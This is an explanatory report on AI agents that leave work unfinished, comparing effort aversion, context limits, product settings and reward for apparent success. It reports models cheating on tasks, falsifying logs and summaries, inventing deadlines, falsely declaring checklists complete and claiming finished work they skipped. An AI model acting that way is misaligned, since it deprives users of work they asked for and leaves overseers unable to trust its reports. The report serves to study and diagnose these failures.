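Suppose the fee is 0.10 and the model's share is 40%. The model earns 0.45 points if it pays and 0.50 if it doesn't. A self-interested model will refuse to pay. It gains 0.05 points, and its partner loses the other 60% of the shared reward, or 0.60 points. If the model's share rises to 50%, paying earns it 0.55 points and becomes the better choice. Economists call this the problem of hidden effort, although here every quantity is visible.

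Malenfant tested five models on 3,015 decisions each, at nine fees. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model paid. "Just below" means that paying was worth 0.05 points less to the model than not paying, and "just above" means that it was worth 0.05 points more.

| Model | Just below the boundary | At the boundary | Just above | All cases where paying lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
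| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

The estimated boundaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra differed from the prediction by an average of only 0.013 and 0.024 points, respectively. These differences come mostly from how the models handled ties. When both choices were worth the same, Sol usually paid and Nemotron usually did not, which shifts the estimated boundary slightly because Malenfant varied the shares in steps of 0.05.

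The other models often chose the option that earned them fewer points, against their assigned interest. They understood the payoffs, since all five models identified the higher-scoring choice at least 99.7% of the time when asked. Fable 5 typically acknowledged that it would lose points and gave the other player's safety as its reason. In the case with payoffs of 0.45 and 0.50, it wrote that it would not "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain".

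Claude Opus 4.8 switched close to the predicted boundary, with an average difference of 0.030. But it paid in 46.3% of all cases where paying lost points, compared with 14.8% of those just below the boundary. It therefore paid more often when the loss was larger, whereas an aversion to effort would produce the opposite pattern. Its written reasons often mentioned the harm to the other player, but these may not be what caused its choices.

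Behaviour also changed a great deal when models played the whole game with each other. Fable 5 paid in 55.6% of cases when the fee was zero and in only 5.6% when it was 0.15, and its pairs never succeeded. In the full game, a model doesn't know whether its partner will pay. With a fee of 0.10 and equal shares, each player earns 0.55 points if both pay and 0.35 if neither does, but a player who pays alone loses 0.10. Paying is better only if the partner is at least 90% likely to pay. A refusal may therefore reflect doubt about the partner rather than reluctance to work.

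Because the fee is part of the scoring, the game cannot show whether a model acquired an aversion to effort in training. Refusing to pay would save almost no tokens, since either choice takes one short line of text.

A modified version could test whether training has made the model reluctant to use tokens. Instead of charging a fee, researchers could put the safety information in a 20,000-token file that the model has to read. If the model treated each token as a loss of 0.00001 points, it would need an extra 20 percentage points of the shared reward before it was willing to read the file. Researchers could then test TRADE-OFF and CAUSE together by comparing the boundary in copies of the model trained with and without a length penalty.

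### Which remedies the results support

The evidence for monitoring is good when the monitoring covers the work itself. The task-gaming researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on a number-guessing game in which it could cheat by looking up the answer. Cheating fell sharply when the prompt said that a grader would review every command, but not when it said that the grader would review a log of guesses that the model could edit. In the log condition, the model cheated in 45 of 94 runs, compared with 41 of 98 before, and falsified the log in 26 of those 45.

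Asking the model to describe its own work was no better. When it had to submit a summary for grading, it cheated in 50 of 89 runs and gave a misleading summary in 46 of those 50. In the chart task, DeepSeek similarly invented measurements in 109 of 691 replies to a review program's question about whether it had verified the time limit. Its reasoning showed no sign that it planned to do so. For the 80 files, the user should therefore rely on a log kept by the software rather than the agent's own list.

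Even that log doesn't reveal careless reading, and rewarding only the final result can make the problem worse. Malenfant automatically rewrote Muse Spark 1.1's instructions to raise its score in the full game. Its success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but it paid for information in only 0.3% of cases, down from 51%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, in which the most valuable option was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

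Malenfant's remedy was to optimise the instructions on sets of cases that looked identical but had different hidden dangers. The method gave extra credit for paying for information only if it improved the result in every case in the set. Muse then paid and succeeded every time, whatever the pattern. For the file task, a developer could use several copies of the folder with faults in different places, so an agent could do well only by reading the files. But the remedy also created unnecessary work, because Muse still paid every time when the pattern was reversed, although the information was worth its cost in only 7.3% of those cases.

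The evidence for partial credit is encouraging but narrower, since each result comes from one model on one kind of task. Partial credit made Qwen-3-Coder-30B start far more repairs and made DeepSeek cheat less on the prime-number task. It also needs an accurate measure of progress. In one repair run, the grader counted 1 remaining error out of 258 and gave a score of 0.996. That error was a syntax error, which can stop a type checker before it finds any others, and the model reported that type errors remained throughout the code. Training on this score could reward models for breaking files.

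Indirect evidence suggests that models are less likely to stop early when given smaller tasks. Almost all quitters given 10 errors had tried to repair something, compared with almost none of those given 258. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also reports that models stop early and claim completion mostly on tasks that are larger, harder and less easily checked. But the error-count experiment did not test whether dividing the large job into small ones would help.

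A rough calculation suggests that dividing 258 errors into 26 batches of about ten, with the same success rates as before, would give about four batches with honest repairs. That is better than none, but the model would also use a workaround on six or seven batches and quit most of the others. Smaller tasks would therefore help most when combined with a reliable check on each batch. A user could give the agent ten files at a time and plant a known fault in some batches to see whether the agent finds it.

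Letting models report failure can reduce cheating, but it may not reduce shirking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip a task they were unable to complete. In the setting with the empty file, gaming fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. The effect was weaker in programming. In the task-gaming study, letting DeepSeek ask the user a question similarly reduced cheating on the faulty prime-number test from 12.2% to 0.4%. No model could complete these tasks honestly as set. On a task that is merely long, an effort-averse agent could use the same permission to avoid the work, so the user would still need to check whether the reported obstacle was real.

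## Reports from deployed systems: unfinished work and its possible causes

Users called AI models lazy long before researchers ran these experiments. In late 2023, people complained that GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, had started returning partial work, such as an outline of the code they had asked for. In December, OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that any change was unintentional and that model behaviour could be unpredictable. The next month, it released a version meant to leave fewer tasks incomplete. OpenAI did not give a cause in either statement. Nolan reports that similar complaints have appeared sporadically since.

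Most of the complaints from 2026 are about agents, which leave a record of the files they open and change. This record makes it possible to measure how much work an agent did as well as how much text it wrote.

### An audit of 6,852 sessions

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, posted a complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It drew on 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 sessions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The sessions came from four projects between late January and early April. openclaweco's *Claude Code's Performance Degrades Significantly* gives these results:

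| Measure | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a block of reasoning | 2,200 characters (to 8 February) | 720 (late February), 560 (early March) |
| Files read per edit | 6.6 (to 12 February) | 2.0 (after 8 March) |
| Whole files written, relative to edits | 4.9% | 10 to 11.1% |
| User prompts with a negative tone | 5.8% | 9.8% |

The fall in files read per edit is the most useful result here, because it measures what the agent did. The ratio could also have fallen if the projects had moved on to simpler changes. But in the later period the agent made one edit in three without reading the surrounding part of the file, and some of those edits put new code between a function and the comment describing it.

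Other results are harder to interpret. A script that searched for signs of stopping early or denying responsibility for a problem found 173 in the 17 days after 8 March and none before, but this comparison means little unless the script also searched the earlier sessions. In the worst replies, the agent reversed its reasoning more than 20 times, which is poor work but doesn't save tokens.

The figures for reasoning length are the least certain. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News, as bcherny, that a February update had hidden the reasoning from users without reducing it. If so, stored transcripts would lack reasoning that had taken place. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* points out that Claude wrote the analysis, and Cherny suggested that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

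Cherny did confirm two changes that could have reduced reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code began to let the model decide how long to think on each turn, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting for Opus 4.6 from high to medium. The audit's baseline for reasoning length ends on 8 February, so the audit may be comparing two models as well as two versions of the software. A difference in training could therefore have contributed.

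### Three faults and their dates

Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

| Change | In force | Models | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
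| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Nolan's summary mentions the attempt to make the model more concise as a cause of the laziness. That attempt can't explain what Laurenzo's audit found, because the audit appeared two weeks before the instruction took effect. The script's 173 matches came from the 17 days after 8 March, before the bug began. Of the three changes, only the lower effort setting was in force during those days. Reasoning first fell in late February, before any of the three changes.

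The change to the effort setting is the best natural experiment of the three. Anthropic lowered the setting, users complained, and Anthropic restored it, without retraining the model. So a model can start to look lazy without any change to its weights, the numbers that training sets. If the same model did better at the higher setting, inability can't explain the drop in quality.

The episode has gaps as an experiment. Anthropic published no figures for files read per edit after it restored the setting, so the main evidence of recovery is the company's statement that it had resolved the problem. The changes also overlapped. Opus 4.6 ran at its old default without either fault for only about six days, between the end of the bug on 10 April and the introduction of Opus 4.7 and the new instruction on 16 April.

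The bug made the agent seem careless by deleting its record of why it had made earlier choices. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it did so on every later turn, and the agent's work got worse. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the software could no longer reuse stored text.

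The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. The models were not told to open fewer files or check less. Yet when Anthropic removed the instruction line by line to measure its effect, one evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One possible reason is that the agents had been using the text between tool calls to plan. The drop shows that a limit on words can reduce the quality of work, but it is not a sign of effort aversion, because the models were following an instruction to be brief.

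Anthropic had tested that instruction for several weeks and found no harm. It also disclosed that it had used training, prompting and product changes to make Opus 4.7 less verbose. It did not describe the training, which may or may not have included a length penalty. Training specific to Opus 4.7 cannot explain Laurenzo's results, which came from earlier models.

### Users who had already chosen high effort

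Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded from Anthropic's account that the models themselves were not to blame. That is a fair conclusion from the three faults, but some complaints don't fit them. In the Hacker News discussion, several users described rushed work at high or maximum effort. One, who claimed to have written the audit's report, had set effort to maximum and turned adaptive thinking off, and accused Anthropic of cutting reasoning for subscribers when its servers were busy. The audit's estimates were lowest at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the system that runs them was unaffected.

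Cherny asked for examples and read five transcripts from one user. He confirmed that every request had used high effort. The agent had written no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning.

This part of the episode bears most on training because, under adaptive thinking, the model decides how much to reason, and it must have learned in training how to decide. A length penalty could have taught it to skip reasoning too readily. The model could also have misjudged which turns were easy, as the models that Sun and colleagues tested often did when choosing their own effort settings. Five transcripts from one user are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, and turns that go wrong may differ from the others in ways besides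 their reasoning.

Anthropic had lowered the default because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen, and because medium effort stretched users' usage limits. In its tests, medium effort had only slightly lowered intelligence on most tasks. Most users kept the new default even after seeing notices about how to change it. But users with the hardest tasks lost the most, as the theory predicts when the same penalty per token applies to everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users cancelled their subscriptions, and that Anthropic was moving business customers to usage-based billing at around the same time.

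### Invented deadlines

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more detailed account of unfinished work the same month. He had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often unsupervised, for long research and programming jobs. Opus 4.5 regularly left out parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then reported that it had finished. Anthropic's lower default cannot explain this, because it did not apply to Opus 4.5.

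In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could run several operations at once and stop them partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the operations and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

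Saving effort doesn't fully explain this. Writing a second version of most functions takes a lot of work, and the step the model left out, switching the program over, was the one most likely to make a test fail. More generally, Greenblatt found that the models tended to skip parts that were both difficult and hard to check.

Greenblatt then tried to make Opus 4.5 finish its work. He told it to work through a checklist before stopping and to have a second copy of the model review the result. When the reviewer found missing work, the model often replied that it was short of time, although it had no deadline. At other times it classed the missing work as a known limitation or deferred it. If he had given it a budget, it used that as a reason to stop. He added a program that let it exit only after it declared the checklist complete, and it sometimes declared this falsely.

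Stopping early because of a budget is weak evidence of an aversion to effort, since a model can reasonably treat a budget as a request to be economical. Stopping because of an invented deadline is harder to excuse. When questioned, Opus 4.5 agreed that it had been looking for a reason to stop, but Greenblatt doubts that the model can observe its own motives well enough for its answer to be better evidence than an outsider's reading of the transcript.

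### Greenblatt's candidate causes

Greenblatt thinks the models learned to stop when they wouldn't be penalized for it, because training either rewarded finishing early or made continuing risky. A length penalty would reward finishing early. Continuing could be risky if the training software cut off any attempt that filled the context window, because a model that kept working then risked losing all credit. But he mainly suspects poor grading of work that is hard to check. If a grader misses an omission but notices a failed attempt, leaving out a difficult part scores better than trying it. He calls this disposition "apparent-success-seeking".

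The context window clearly affects when the models stop. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its 200,000-token window ran out, even though Anthropic had reported that this model no longer rushed near the limit in Anthropic's own set-up. Opus 4.6 has a window of 1 million tokens, and Greenblatt saw it stop early at roughly 500,000 to 700,000. The much later stopping point suggests that the total amount of work was not the only factor, and stopping well short of 1 million suggests that the limit was not the only factor either. But these are two different models, and Greenblatt's tasks changed at about the time he switched.

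Greenblatt got more complete work by dividing jobs into smaller tasks, having a reviewer look for gaps and giving the remaining work to a new agent with an empty context window. This suggests that long contexts may have contributed to the unfinished work, though smaller tasks are also easier to check. A very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6 spend too long on unproductive steps, which would be surprising if the model tended to do as little as possible.

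All of this is one researcher's experience, and Greenblatt says the jobs he gives AI models are harder, longer and less supervised than most. He also says some of the failures may reflect limited ability. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be much reduced within a year, and was more confident of this for early stopping than for exaggerated reports.

### The 80 files

The real complaint behind the 80 files came from one user, whose experience Stuart Russell described to Nolan. The user had asked Claude Code to point out problems and fix what it could. The agent opened 11 files, then supplied a full report and said it had finished all 80.

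Nolan gives no log, model version or effort setting, so the case cannot establish the cause. The agent probably did not run out of room in its context window unless the files were very long or the session already held a lot of text. To fill a window of 200,000 tokens, the 11 files would have to average about 18,000 tokens each, or some 13,500 words. An aversion to effort could explain why the agent left 69 files unopened, but not why it still gave a full report. Training that rewarded a convincing account of the work might explain that.

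Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, blames training. He told Nolan that companies train models to solve problems without "too much compute, for obvious economic reasons", and that the resulting implicit goals can conflict with a user's instructions. The first claim is well supported, since several developers have disclosed penalties on tokens, but he cites no experiment for the second. He also describes laziness as a form of reward hacking, in which a model takes the easiest route to a result and then covers it up. This is a different mechanism, which could operate even if training never penalized compute.

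The behavior of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, fits that mechanism better. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including changing code that did not exist. No amount of effort would have completed that task, so the false claim cannot have saved any useful work.

### What system cards measure

Developers test for some of these failures before release and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. Most of the tests measure whether a model reports its work honestly, which is easier to score than whether it did enough.

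Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. Anthropic also measures how often a model's summary of a coding session is dishonest, for example because it omits something important. Digital Applied (2026) gives rates of 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 4.8 gave 3.7%. These large improvements should make shirking easier to detect, but an agent that opened only 11 files would still pass if it admitted leaving the work unfinished.

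Anthropic describes a test called "lazy investigation" that it ran on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The model has to find out why a computing job is failing, and confusing evidence points to a machine that is healthy. A careless model takes that machine out of service. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to reach the right conclusion on every problem.

Anthropic acknowledges that the test has a weakness as a measure of effort. It includes only problems where the right course is to do nothing, so cautious models do well even if they investigate little. Opus 4.7 scored higher than the more capable Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant to act. To distinguish thorough investigation from caution, the test would need an equal number of cases in which the machine was faulty.

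A second test comes closer to measuring work. A colleague gives the model an incorrect command for an unfamiliar tool and asks for something similar, and the model should read the documentation before running anything. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum, but the complaints are about larger jobs than reading one document.

Anthropic also had other models probe Opus 5 in about 3,200 simulated sessions, and a judge model scored the results on several dozen measures, including one for false claims of completion and one for failure to disclose "bad or lazy behavior". Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the scenarios it chose. Users therefore cannot use them to estimate how often an agent will leave files unread.

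Before release, some outside users found that Opus 5 investigated too little or did not fully complete their instructions. Others saw it overthink, and Anthropic's own staff saw it verify the same answers repeatedly, especially at higher effort. An internal review of the card also raised the problem that when Opus 5 directs other agents, it can pass on their claims to the user without checking them. An agent could therefore report the 80 files as finished because a helper had told it so.

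The training records are more revealing, since any length penalty would have applied during training. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 summarise about 1.5 million attempts from the last phase of Opus 5's training. On coding tasks, Opus 5 often added tests, repairs and new files that the user had not requested, but it also sometimes cut corners. In one attempt it decided to check its program "quickly mentally", wrote "trust" and submitted the program without running it. In another it guessed the answer to a puzzle about a folded cube and then described an analysis it had not done. A general aversion to effort would not predict the extra files, but a drive to produce work that looks good could lead to both the additions and the shortcuts.

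### Five explanations compared

The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how it fares with these reports.

| Explanation | Prediction | Reports that fit | Reports that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained effort aversion | Less work as jobs grow, even at high effort, with room to spare and on easy steps | Rushed work at maximum effort; Opus 4.6 stopping with 300,000 or more tokens left | Extra tests and files; repeated checking |
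| Context limits | Stopping late in the window; recovery in an empty one | Opus 4.5 finishing just before its limit; new agents completing the work | Opus 4.6 stopping around halfway; probably the 80 files |
| Reward for apparent success | Omissions where checking is hard, with a polished report | The full report on 80 files; the unused new functions; Codex's false claims | The link between stopping and the size of the window |
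| Product settings | Sudden change on the date of an update, reversed with the setting | Claude Code in March and April 2026 | Opus 4.5's omissions; complaints at maximum effort |
| Inability | Failure on hard parts, whatever the credit or effort | Codex's impossible tasks; some of the skipped difficult parts | Quality returning with the effort setting |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A long job might bring a model near its context limit, where it finishes up out of learned habit, and training on a weak grader might then affect how it reports its work. Length penalties could strengthen the habit without being its only cause.

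Of the possible causes, product settings have the best evidence, because Anthropic changed a known setting and then changed it back. Reward for apparent success explains more of the remaining details than effort aversion does, especially the false reports and the skipped parts that are hard to check. But a model could have learned both. In the experiment with type errors, a model promised partial credit started repairs that it had otherwise left alone. None of the users who reported unfinished work varied the credit in that way.

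A user could distinguish between some of the explanations by giving an agent 80 short files that fit easily in its context window, using the highest effort setting, and logging every file it opens. Context limits and a low default effort setting would then be unlikely to explain any skipped files. If the agent read every file when told that the user would inspect the log, but skipped some when told that only the report mattered, it would be responding to oversight. If it skipped more files as the list grew, even though oversight stayed the same and the files still fit easily in the window, an aversion to effort would become more plausible.

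### Why complaints cannot settle the cause

Complaints are a poor guide to how often agents leave work unfinished. Suppose an agent leaves 1% of a million jobs unfinished. If users check one job in ten, they find 1,000 of the 10,000 failures, and if they post about one in 50 of those, there will be 20 public complaints. Twice as many jobs would produce 40 complaints with no change in the agent. If a famous case then led users to check three jobs in ten, the number would rise to 120.

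Users rarely discover that a model has read something carelessly, so they complain about it even less often. People have little reason to post about an agent that finished the job. Laurenzo's audit avoided part of this problem by counting ordinary sessions as well as bad ones, but it covered only four demanding projects, and its authors began it because they had already noticed a decline. Anthropic says it struggled at first to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

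Better sampling would not show what in training caused the unfinished work. An outsider can hold the model version and effort setting constant, but cannot obtain a copy trained without the penalty, which CAUSE requires. Comparing successive releases does not isolate the penalty's effect, because the data, graders and context window may also have changed. The model's reasoning might help, but it is often hidden or summarised.

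Even with full internal access, Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause of the bug, and it failed to detect the harm from a two-sentence instruction in several weeks of testing. It eventually measured that harm by deleting the instruction and running the same model again. To measure the effect of a length penalty, it would have to repeat the relevant part of the training without one, because a penalty cannot be deleted from a finished model.
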